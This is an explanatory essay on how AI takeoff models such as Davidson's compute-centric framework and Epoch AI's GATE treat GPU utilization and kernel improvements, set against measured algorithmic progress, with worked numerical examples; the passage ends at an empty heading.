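# Software optimization in AI takeoff models: one-time gain or compounding input?

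## Effective compute, peak throughput and utilization

Takeoff models are simulations, based largely on the economics of growth, that estimate how fast artificial intelligence will improve once AI systems help to build their successors. They need an estimate of software progress, which comes partly from better methods of training AI and partly from better use of the chips already in data centres. If better code made every existing AI chip do twice the useful work, progress might continue at its old pace from a higher starting point, or the gain might lead to further acceleration. Which of these happens depends on a few simple quantities that are easily confused.

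### Takeoff and effective compute

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating all of it, or beyond. Writers define its start and end differently. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. He notes that the book *Superintelligence* starts later, at human-level AI, and ends at systems far above that level.

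The amount of computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. The rate of computation is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The amounts in AI are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A doubling is about 0.3 OOM.

AI systems use computation in two phases. In training, a system adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, as it processes a large body of data. In inference, the trained system does tasks. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research institute Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost because the developer can copy the trained parameters any number of times. It treats inference as a cost that recurs with every use. Better use of the chips lets a developer train a larger system in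 the same time or run more copies of the one it has.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, S, which is the number of effective FLOP that one physical FLOP is worth relative to a base year. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. S would then be 10 on a 2020 base, and a developer who ran 10²⁴ physical FLOP would have 10²⁵ effective FLOP. Doubling S has the same effect as doubling physical FLOP. This lets modellers track a single number, but that number doesn't show how a doubling came about.

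### Why the same calculation can run slowly or fast

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many arithmetic operations in parallel. A chip's peak throughput is the highest FLOP/s it can deliver in a given number format (numbers of a given length in bits). *GATE* uses a round figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for AI training when the paper was published.

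Programmers use that arithmetic through kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. *TileMaxSim* (2026), a paper on code for ranking search results, describes how a kernel reads its inputs from the chip's main memory, computes, and writes its outputs back. Moving the data often takes longer than the computation. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes a second to and from main memory. Dividing the peak throughput by that figure gives about 300, so the chip has to do about 300 operations for every byte it moves to keep its arithmetic units from waiting for data.

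Some operations cannot come near the chip's peak throughput. To add two long lists of 16-bit numbers, the chip reads four bytes and writes two for every addition. Moving six bytes per FLOP limits the chip to about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of its peak, however good the code is. Multiplying two large matrices requires far less memory traffic per FLOP, because each number is used in thousands of multiplications and the chip can fetch it once and reuse it. Engineers call the addition memory-bound and the matrix multiplication compute-bound. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026) draws the two limits as lines on a graph called a "roofline", with each kernel as a dot below them.

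How far a GPU falls below its peak throughput depends on the programmer. If several operations need the same input, one kernel can do them all and read the input once. Speed also depends on how the work is divided among the GPU's clusters of arithmetic units, of which an H100 has 132. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), which presents a simulator for AI inference, gives an example in which nine equal blocks of work run on four clusters. The work takes three rounds, and three of the four clusters are idle in the last one. The chip completes nine blocks in the time it could have completed twelve, so a quarter of its capacity goes unused, before counting any other losses. *ForgeKernel* (2026) adds that a kernel's speed also depends on how data is laid out in memory and how transfers overlap with computation, and that tuning the details may not make up for the wrong structure.

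Attention, the operation by which a language model relates each piece of a text to the others, can run much faster on the same GPU when software moves less data to and from memory. A standard implementation writes large intermediate tables to main memory and reads them back. FlashAttention kernels process the tables in small tiles that stay on the chip. On Nvidia's A100, an older GPU, *FlashAttention-2* (2023) measured attention at 3 to 10 times the speed of a standard implementation. Whole training runs were at most 2.8 times as fast as a baseline without FlashAttention, because a training step also includes many other operations.

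### Model FLOP utilization

Utilization, u, is the share of peak throughput that does useful work. For training and serving AI models the usual measure is model FLOP utilization, or MFU:

MFU = FLOP the model logically requires ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × elapsed seconds × number of chips)

The numerator of utilization counts only the computation that the model's mathematics requires. Training code often discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) excludes this repeated work, so it doesn't raise utilization even though it keeps the chip busy. The denominator includes all elapsed time, so waiting for data or other chips lowers utilization. Utilization also depends on which peak is used. The Olmo-core report divides by the chip's 16-bit peak even for runs in an 8-bit format, to keep its figures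 comparable, and warns that the results don't measure utilization of the 8-bit peak.

MFU has a confusing neighbour. The "GPU utilization" on an operator's monitoring screen is usually the share of time in which the chip is running any kernel at all, good or bad. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, recorded both figures in almost 3,000 training runs on six kinds of GPU. As they raised the batch size, the number of text samples a chip handles together, from 1 to 128, MFU climbed from about 1% to between 28% and 44%. On the one AMD chip in the set, the monitoring figure stood at 100% the whole way. (They had switched off FlashAttention-style kernels, so the MFU values are no guide to what these chips can reach.)

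An example with round numbers shows how MFU affects a training run. A developer wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a combined peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

| MFU | Useful FLOP/s | Length of the run |
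|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 × 10¹⁸ | about 17 days |
| 80% | 8 × 10¹⁸ | about 9 days |
| 100% | 10¹⁹ | about 7 days |

Raising utilization from 40% to 80% saves more than a week with the same chips and produces the same trained model. The last row is the shortest possible time for these chips, this number format and this amount of required work. Nobody reaches it in practice, because peak figures assume that every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle. That never happens when a model is serving users, according to *Model FLOPs utilization*, a glossary entry from SemiAnalysis, which benchmarks AI chips. Generating text is usually memory-bound, so its MFU is low even when the code is good.

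### Fewer operations, or more of them per second

Suppose a researcher finds a training method that reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, 3 × 10²⁴. With MFU still at 40%, the 17-day run now takes about 9 days, the same as if utilization had doubled. This is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. A utilization gain leaves the required FLOP unchanged but gets more useful FLOP per second out of the same chip.

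Writing A for the quality of the algorithms relative to the base year, the two gains enter one product:

effective FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds × u × A

Doubling u has the same effect on effective compute as doubling A. But S is effective FLOP per physical FLOP, so whether gains in u count as software progress depends on what "physical FLOP" means. If it means everything the chips could deliver at their peak, then S is u × A, and better kernels count as software progress. If it means only the useful FLOP that the chips did deliver, then S is A alone, and better kernels count as more physical computation. Both readings are defensible, but a forecaster who takes S from one and physical compute from the other will count utilization twice or leave it out.

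Utilization and algorithms have very different amounts of room left to improve. Utilization cannot pass 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 OOM. The limit for algorithms is not known and has to be estimated. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates the remaining room at 12 OOMs, with a range of 9 to 15. It compares the training run of a future model with the computation in a human lifetime of learning, then allows for better data and better algorithms than the brain has. Forethought, a research organisation, rightly calls this a rough note, since the comparison assumes that one FLOP in a machine is worth about as much as one in a brain. But even if the estimate were ten OOMs too high, algorithms would still have far more room left than utilization.

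### Level effects and growth effects

Economists have long distinguished level effects, which raise a quantity once by some factor, from growth effects, which lastingly raise its rate of growth. In *Tax Reform Affects The Level Of Economic Output*, Page used this distinction to dispute the claim that a tax reform would permanently speed up American economic growth. He argued that even the best reform would probably raise output once without changing the long-run growth rate.

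The first row below shows effective compute that starts at 1 and doubles every year. The second row adds one extra doubling at the start, and in the third, effective compute triples every year instead of doubling.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Level effect | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2,048 |
| Growth effect | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 59,049 |

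The level effect puts the series permanently one year ahead of where it would have been. The growth effect starts out behind the level effect, overtakes it before the end of the second year, and is far ahead by the tenth. *The fiscal mix and output*, from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, points out that a level effect also produces growth for a while, as output moves up to its new level. If engineers took two years to double the utilization of the world's chips, anyone who measured only those two years would see faster growth and might mistakenly expect it to continue.

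### A small gain that arrives quickly

One view is that utilization gains will soon run out. Some kernels are already close to the limit. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, profiled an attention kernel on Nvidia's B200 and found that removing every remaining idle cycle would raise its throughput by only about 3.7%. Whole training runs do much worse than the best single kernel, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% model FLOPs utilization (MFU) for steady stretches of training on the newer B300. But even from 21%, perfect code could raise throughput by a factor of less than five, and then the gains would stop. On this view, utilization matters little to a takeoff that has to cross several orders of magnitude.

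The opposing view starts from how many chips a software improvement can reach, and how quickly. In *GATE*'s equations, better software improves the chips already in service as well as all future ones, whereas better hardware improves only chips bought afterwards. Retrofit, the installation of better software on existing chips, needs no factory. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the delay at many months for new chip technology and years for new chip factories, and gives software the shortest delays. A kernel that doubled utilization everywhere would therefore act like a doubling of the world's stock of AI chips, without the wait. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) says that leading training runs often reach only about 20% MFU and that inference is often in single digits, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Together AI has its own team of kernel writers,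 so it is not a neutral source, but its figure for training is close to the one in the Beam report.

These two views are largely compatible, because the ceiling limits the size of the gain and the ease of copying governs its speed. A fleet of chips at 40% utilization can gain at most a factor of 2.5, and it might gain most of that in a few months. If effective compute doubles every year, a factor of 2.5 equals about 16 months of ordinary progress, which would be a large jump during a takeoff of two or three years but barely noticeable if spread over a decade. Some of the extra computation would go to AI systems that do software research, so whether the gain stays a level effect depends on how much further efficiency that research can find, not on the gain's size or speed.

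## How Davidson's model and GATE represent software progress

Epoch AI coded Davidson's model before publishing *GATE* in March 2025, and the two models have a lot in common. Both represent all software progress as a single quantity that rises with research effort, with no separate variable for a gain such as better kernels. A forecaster who wants to include such a gain has to put it in a variable meant for something else, and the forecast depends on which variable they choose.

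### Distance and speed

Davidson measures what AI can do by the effective compute in the largest training run, which he writes as a product:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Effective compute is the product of software, FLOP per dollar and spending, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If software grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 25% and spending at 45%, effective compute grows at 100%. These rates compound continuously, so 100% growth multiplies effective compute by 2.7 in a year, and 70% growth doubles it.

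The length of a takeoff is then a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the "effective FLOP gap", Davidson's term for how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 4 OOMs, and he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible, but the evidence is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which implies a gap of about 5 OOMs. The relation between brain size and intelligence in humans and animals suggests about 2.

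To estimate the speed, Davidson starts with a toy model in which AI doesn't help with research. Once governments and companies "wake up" to what AI is worth, worldwide spending on chips grows at 22% a year and software improves at 31%. FLOP per dollar doubles every three years at first and faster later on. For a few years, the developer of the largest training run can also use a growing share of the world's chips. Together, these raise effective compute by about 0.7 OOM a year, falling to 0.4 once that share can't grow any further. At an average of 0.5 OOM a year, crossing 4 OOMs takes 8 years. Software contributes about 0.13 OOM a year, or between a fifth and a third of the total.

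### What changes when AI does research

Davidson's main simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, adds AI's contribution to its own development. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three core production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each turns labour, capital and effective compute into output. At every time step, the model calculates the effective compute used in the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks in the economy and in research, which speeds up research and lets AI do more tasks in the next step.

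Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much there. AI at least keeps up on its half, so total output doubles. If there are far more AIs than there were people, output can rise by up to another factor of four, but the tasks people still do limit the gain. Davidson therefore puts the effect on the economy between twofold and eightfold, and he applies the same reasoning to research. He also assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than the rest. Software research also requires chips for experiments, so a shortage of physical compute can hold back progress however many AI researchers there are.

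With his best-guess inputs but no automation, the full model gives a takeoff of about 12 years, longer than the toy model's because it includes more bottlenecks. Automation shortens this to about 5 years. He then runs a Monte Carlo analysis, drawing inputs at random from the ranges he considers plausible. The median takeoff is 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The *Description* gives a median of 3.6 years, so the figure isn't reliable to the decimal place.

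All of this growth is continuous, which Davidson lists as an assumption. He adjusts his final estimates by eye to allow for sudden progress that the model can't represent.

### Where a better kernel would go

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* defines software by the number of FLOP needed to train a given system, so a faster kernel does not count as software progress. In the notation of the previous section, Davidson's S is A alone, and a gain in utilization counts as an increase in FLOP per dollar.

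But that only works if FLOP per dollar means the FLOP that chips actually deliver, and the report isn't consistent about this. A footnote on the cost of running a human brain's worth of computation assumes an A100 produces about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is roughly a third of the chip's 16-bit peak and realistic for useful work. Elsewhere, the report assumes "perfect utilisation" to estimate that the world's discrete GPUs can produce 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and warns that such estimates could easily be wrong by an order of magnitude.

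This hardly matters for most of the forecast, because the model depends on the growth rate of FLOP per dollar, which constant utilization doesn't affect. If a chip delivers 40% of its peak every year, its delivered performance grows as fast as its peak. Only changes in utilization cause a problem, because the report assumes, for simplicity, that every increase in FLOP per dollar comes from hardware research. The Full Takeoff Model also includes a delay between that research and the resulting chips. A better kernel comes from software research and needs no new chips, so a forecaster who enters it as hardware progress attributes the gain to the wrong research and dates it too late.

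Entering a better kernel as software fixes the timing but causes a different error. The model counts experiment compute as physical compute, so a rise in S doesn't let researchers run more experiments. A better kernel would, because it speeds up experiments just as it does any other run on the same chips.

It is less clear whether Davidson's model has a ceiling on software progress. The report explicitly makes the returns to hardware research fall towards zero as FLOP per dollar nears its physical limits, but for software it just multiplies the growth of research spending by a constant. However, *GATE*'s appendix attributes to Davidson a limit based on the human brain. Ajeya Cotra estimates that a person performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 30 years of life, and Davidson's median estimate for training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms is 10³⁶ FLOP, which would leave room for about 12 OOMs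 of improvement. A ceiling that far away would have little effect during a takeoff of 4 OOMs, and it is separate from the ceiling on utilization.

### The equation for S in GATE

Davidson decides in advance how fast human investment will grow. In *GATE* an imaginary social planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to spend on chips, on other capital, and on hardware and software research. Software then improves according to this equation:

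growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × (log S_max − log S) ÷ log S_max

I is yearly spending on software research. The last part of the equation is a ceiling term, which slows growth as S approaches its maximum. (The published version also has the log of the starting value of S, but S starts at 1, so that log is zero.)

| Symbol | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| I at the start | Spending on software research | $5 billion a year |
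| λ (lambda) | How strongly growth responds to spending | 0.14 |
| φ (phi) | How quickly further gains get harder to find | 0.32 |
| S_max | Highest possible software efficiency | 10⁴ |
| θ (theta) | Scales the result to match observed growth | 0.0307 |

The developers chose θ so that S initially grows at 70% a year, doubling in about a year. With λ at 0.14, doubling spending raises the growth rate by only 10%, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. With φ at 0.32, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 20%, because the easier ideas have already been found.

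The paper gives conflicting figures for some of these values. Its table of software parameters lists S_max as 10⁴, but the text below gives 10⁵. The table lists λ as 0.0625, but the text gives 0.14, and only 0.14 yields θ = 0.0307. A heading puts initial research spending at $10 billion, but the estimate beneath it is $5 billion.

### Returns to research, in people and in money

λ and φ pull against each other. If spending grows steadily, I^λ pushes the growth of S up and S^(−φ) drags it down. Leaving the ceiling aside, the two balance when φ times the growth rate of S equals λ times the growth rate of spending. S then grows λ/φ times as fast as spending. Cumulative spending grows at the same rate as yearly spending in this situation, so λ/φ is also r, the number of doublings of software efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research input buys.

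Both models take 1.25 as their starting point for r in software. For comparison, Davidson's median for hardware is 5.2. His software estimate rests on weak data, as he readily admits. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures research effort by the number of authors of AI papers, weighted by salaries in their countries. Between 2012 and 2020 this effort grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Davidson assumes that software for training advanced AI doubles every 2.5 years, which is growth of 28%. Dividing 28% by those three rates gives an r of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.7. He suspects that the true growth of research effort was at the low end or below, hence the higher r. (His φ is not *GATE*'s φ. In his convention r is 1/(1 − φ), so a φ of 0.2 gives 1.25.)

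*GATE* draws on a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, who found an r of around 1.25 in several fields of software and a λ of about 0.4 for human labour in the development of the chess program Stockfish. Dividing 0.4 by 1.25 gives the φ of 0.32. But the planner in *GATE* allocates money rather than researchers, and the developers assume that a 10% rise in spending adds only about 3.5% to research labour, presumably because good researchers are scarce and part of the increase goes to higher pay. They therefore multiply 0.4 by 0.35 to get the default λ of 0.14. They keep φ at 0.32, so r falls to 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44.

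The difference between 1.25 and 0.44 has a large effect on how much input research needs as software improves. Again ignoring the ceiling, once S has risen a hundredfold, restoring research to its original speed takes about 40 times the original effort if the input is labour, and about 37,000 times the original budget if it is money. That budget would be $186 trillion a year, more than the $110 trillion that *GATE* uses for world output.

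The two values also fall on opposite sides of 1, which matters when AI systems do the research, because doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. At an r of 1.25, the doubled research input is more than enough to double S again, so growth can speed up without new chips. At 0.44, it is far from enough, and growth fades unless something else adds to the research effort.

AI researchers are a form of labour, so 1.25 would seem to be the relevant figure once they do most of the work. Spending on chips can add more of them without raising anyone's salary, so the reason for the 0.35 largely disappears. The developers argue that spending becomes the more relevant measure as AI reduces the need for human researchers, and users can raise λ. But λ stays fixed for the whole simulation, while the shift from people to machines would happen partway through. The feedback in *GATE*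 is also less direct than in Davidson's model. Better software raises effective compute, AI takes over more tasks, the economy grows, and the planner has more money for research.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper, made this complaint more broadly in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He couldn't tell how the model handles AIs that get better at research as developers train them with more compute, and he thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. He also noted that it doesn't separate compute for research experiments from compute for training and use. When he ran the model online, its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. He spent only about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, but the equations support his point about the research loop. Money is the only input to software research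 in *GATE*, and the equation doesn't make a dollar of research more productive as AI improves.

### How the ceiling works

The ceiling term falls linearly with the logarithm of S, from 1 at the start to zero at S_max. With an S_max of 10⁴, each tenfold increase in S lowers the term by 0.25 and weakens growth accordingly.

The same formula gives very different results when the maximum is close. The table shows the total gain at which the ceiling term falls to each level, both for the cap of 2.5 for chips at 40% utilization and for *GATE*'s default cap.

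| Share of original growth left | Maximum gain 2.5 | Maximum gain 10⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.26 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 100 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 1,000 |

If utilization and S both started growing at 70% a year and only their ceilings slowed them, utilization's growth rate would fall to half its initial value after about 11 months, and S's would after about nine years. By then, utilization would have almost stopped growing.

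*GATE* calls its estimate of S_max highly speculative and bases it on three rough arguments. The first takes a theoretical minimum for the size of a network that fits a given set of data and applies it to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. This suggests that a leading image classifier could have been trained with 10 OOMs fewer FLOP. The second, a comparison with the human brain, gives 12 OOMs. The third notes that algorithms have improved by about 4 OOMs since 2014 and that another 4 seem more likely than not. The default is close to 4 OOMs, the lowest of the three figures, and users can choose anything from 50 to 10⁸. Even 50 is far above the room left in utilization, so S cannot represent utilization alone at any permitted setting. All three arguments also concern the number of FLOP a task needs, not how well chips are used.

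Greenblatt's review also lists the fall in returns near the limits among the hardest and most important questions about takeoff, and he found *GATE*'s handling of it unclear. The ceiling term in the published equations resolves this by specifying exactly how growth falls. But the paper gives no evidence that the decline is linear, and defends the term as a flexible way to try out different beliefs about the limits. With the same S_max, research might continue at full speed until the last order of magnitude or slow down much earlier, and the resulting takeoffs would be very different.

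### Old chips and new chips

*GATE* does get one feature of software right that matters a great deal for utilization. Its equation for the total stock of effective compute, C, is:

change in C per year = C × growth rate of S − δ × C + new chips × S

Here δ is the share of chips that go out of service each year, 30% by default, and "new chips" is the computing capacity that the year's investment buys, which depends on hardware efficiency, H. Growth in S multiplies all of C, so software gains apply to old chips as well as new ones, while hardware gains affect only new purchases.

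A simple example shows the size of this asymmetry. A fleet starts with 100 units of capacity, loses 30% a year and gains 60 units a year from new purchases. In the second row of the table, software efficiency doubles at the start. In the third row, hardware efficiency doubles instead, so the same money buys 120 units a year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
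| No improvement | 100 | 130 | 151 | 166 | 183 |
| Software doubles | 200 | 260 | 302 | 331 | 366 |
| Hardware doubles | 100 | 190 | 253 | 297 | 350 |

The hardware improvement is eventually worth almost as much, but it takes years to spread through the fleet. In another review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub singled out this asymmetry for praise. He called it very real for the industry and central to how investment plays out, and said he knew of no earlier economic model that included it.

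So *GATE* already contains the retrofit property. If S doubled overnight, the world's effective compute would double too. But S cannot jump like that, because the equation sets its growth rate and only more spending can raise that rate, with a λ of 0.14. To rise by a factor of 2.5 in six months, S would have to grow about 2.6 times as fast as it does at the start, which would take nearly a thousand times the initial research budget, or almost $5 trillion a year. The model also uses one-year time steps, so it could not clearly show changes that happened within a few months.

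### No place for utilization

*GATE*'s equations for compute have no term for utilization. *GATE* calculates initial hardware efficiency as if an H100 ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, its approximate peak, every second of the year. At a price of $40,000, this comes to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar.

Two features of the model could be mistaken for utilization. The paper starts from estimates that all the world's AI hardware could perform between 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, then cuts the compute available for running AI to 10²⁸ because not all of this hardware could realistically go to AI. This one-time deduction is for chips that are busy with something else, and nothing in the model reverses it. The paper also caps "usable" compute at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, ten OOMs above the starting figure of 10²⁸, based on a limit on the heat that computers may add to the Earth.

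*GATE* counts hardware at its peak performance, so a better kernel should count toward S, unlike in Davidson's model, where S excludes kernels. Whether the 70% growth rate includes any such gains depends on what the studies behind it measured.

Because *GATE* includes utilization in S, a gain in utilization slows later growth in S. Suppose better kernels alone raise S by a factor of 2.5. The term S^(−φ) then cuts future growth by a quarter, as if researchers had used up the easiest ideas for better algorithms, and the ceiling term cuts it by another tenth. Growth of 70% a year drops to 47%. But a faster kernel doesn't make a better training method harder to find. *GATE* would therefore apply the kernel gain to every chip but understate the software progress that follows.

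A forecaster could avoid the penalty by leaving S unchanged and multiplying the initial stock of compute by 2.5. This gets the size of the gain right, but only if the gain arrives at the start of the simulation, before AI has taken over any research.

### Why modellers still use one smooth number

Representing software with a single variable, S, keeps the problem small enough to solve. *GATE*'s program searches for the best plan by adjusting five choices for each of 160 years, or 800 numbers, through repeated small changes that improve the plan. A second kind of software with its own research budget would add another 160 numbers. A sudden gain when research crosses some threshold would be harder to handle, because the method relies on small changes in the plan having small effects.

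GATE's developers list the reduction of all algorithmic progress to one dimension among the model's limitations. Epoch AI's user guide calls the model's quantitative predictions uncertain and unreliable, and recommends the model for studying the broad dynamics of automation. At its default settings, the model immediately allocates 20% of the world's output to AI development, a result that the *GATE* announcement itself calls unrealistic. The range for the initial compute available to run AI spans two orders of magnitude. A missing factor of 2.5 may seem small next to errors of that size.

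There is also a better argument than convenience. Software progress consists of many separate improvements, most of which probably run out. Golub asked in his review how much would change if the growth curves in *GATE* were really "logistic curves masquerading as exponential", which rise steeply and then flatten. Often, very little would change. Ten improvements of 2.5 times each, one of them better kernels, multiply to about 9,500, almost exactly the default S_max. If one arrived every 16 months, S would grow at about 70% a year for 13 years, and in yearly figures the steps would be hard to tell from a smooth curve.

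This averaging depends on the steps being spread out enough, as they would be over years of scattered work by human engineers. But an AI system that became good at writing kernels could make most of the remaining utilization gain available at once for every common chip and model. If it were as good at other kinds of optimization, several of the ten steps might come in the same year. S would then jump at the point in a takeoff when AI had begun to do the research, and neither model can represent this jump.

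## Whether measured algorithmic progress includes utilization gains

*GATE*'s S should include better kernels, because the model counts hardware at its peak speed, but the 70% growth rate used for S leaves them out. The studies behind that figure counted the operations needed to train an AI system to a fixed level of performance, and a faster kernel does the same operations in less time. Extrapolating the trend in algorithmic progress therefore doesn't account for better use of the chips.

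### Counting operations instead of time

Brundage (2015) pointed out in *Modeling Progress in AI* that better software can raise a system's level of performance, or let it do the same task equally well in less time on the same hardware. Timing a task on a fixed machine would capture every gain in speed, whether it came from fewer operations or from better use of the chip. But machines also change over a decade, which makes times from different years hard to compare. Counting FLOP avoids this problem because a FLOP was the same amount of arithmetic in 2012 as in 2023, but the count doesn't measure how fast that arithmetic runs.

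Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used this method in 2020 to look at how many FLOP it took to train a system to the level of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this number fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu followed in 2022 with a study of computer vision. *GATE* gives their result as 0.4 OOM a year, or a halving every nine months. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and found that the FLOP needed for a given performance had fallen by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving every eight or nine months. *GATE* cites all three studies. Its own rate of 70% a year, a halving every 12 months, lies between their results.

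### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then fitted a simple relation:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more computation, and b is how good its training methods and data are. Comparing models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way gave a k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the FLOP needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. This figure is very uncertain because the estimate of k uses only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series. Depending on the Llama generation used, the yearly reduction in FLOP could be anywhere from a factor of 1 (no progress) to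 a factor of 50.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations and calculated each innovation's "compute-equivalent gain", f. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some performance, the new one needs C/f. Most innovations gave less than a factor of 2. The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to transformers, which gave a larger gain as training runs grew. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical training run for a notable model in 2023, their results account for a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. The switch to early transformers contributed a factor of 352 to that total.

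Transformers probably reduced training time by even more than that factor, which measures only the reduction in FLOP. An LSTM has to process the words of a text in order, whereas a transformer in training can process them all at once, which makes much better use of a GPU.

At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times a year. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, tracked the least training compute with which any model had reached a given capability. A reader of the essay's copy on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That seems a fair objection if the question is how fast the best methods improve.

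| Study | What it tracks | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training FLOP, image classification | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training FLOP, computer vision | 2.5× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Training FLOP, language models | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training FLOP, language models | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training FLOP, many benchmarks | 6× |
| MIRI | Training FLOP, many benchmarks | 16–60× |

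These estimates of "software" progress differ enormously, but all of them count training FLOP, so they leave out improvements to kernels, which are plainly software. They do include gains from better training data, which few people would call software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of the measured gain.

### Why a faster kernel doesn't change the trend

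Suppose a developer trains one model in 2024 and another in 2025 to the same score, using the same 10,000 chips with a combined peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

| | FLOP needed | MFU | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 35 days |
| 2025, better algorithm | 3 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 17 days |
| 2025, better algorithm and better kernels | 3 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 9 days |

The better kernels halve the training time, but a study of algorithmic progress compares 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and finds a twofold gain with or without them. Gundlach and colleagues list FlashAttention among the advances that save time and energy without changing FLOP counts.

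Utilization can still get into the trend by accident, because many developers don't publish the FLOP of their training runs and researchers have to estimate them. If researchers know the number of parameters and the amount of training data, they can calculate the FLOP without knowing how fast the chips ran. Otherwise they may multiply the peak speed of the chips by the length of the run and an assumed utilization. *GATE* mentions an estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra that relied partly on hardware details.

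If a researcher assumed 30% utilization for both years in the example, they would estimate 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 2024 and 2.25 × 10²⁴ for 2025. Algorithmic progress would look fourfold instead of twofold, because the estimate attributes the whole gain from better kernels to the algorithm. It isn't clear how much this error affects the published trends, but it is most likely for recent models from secretive companies.

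### Peak speed in the hardware series

If the software trend doesn't include kernel gains, the hardware trend might. That depends on whether FLOP per dollar is calculated from a chip's peak throughput or the throughput it achieves in practice.

*GATE* starts from the H100's peak speed, and hardware efficiency initially grows by 27.5% a year. Longer price-performance trends almost have to be based on manufacturers' peak figures too, though the evidence for this is thinner, because a chip's actual speed depends on the program and old chips rarely ran the programs that matter now. A series of peak figures does not include gains from better kernels for an existing chip.

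The alternative is to use a realistic speed, such as the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for an A100 in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*. At the report's rental price of $1 an hour, this comes to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. A kernel that doubled the A100's useful speed would double this figure but wouldn't change a figure based on the chip's peak speed.

A model that combines peak FLOP per dollar with the FLOP needed to reach a fixed score therefore omits utilization from both measures. At least for models that use these data, the algorithmic trend mostly excludes kernel gains, contrary to the common claim that takeoff models already include them there.

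### Where utilization does show up

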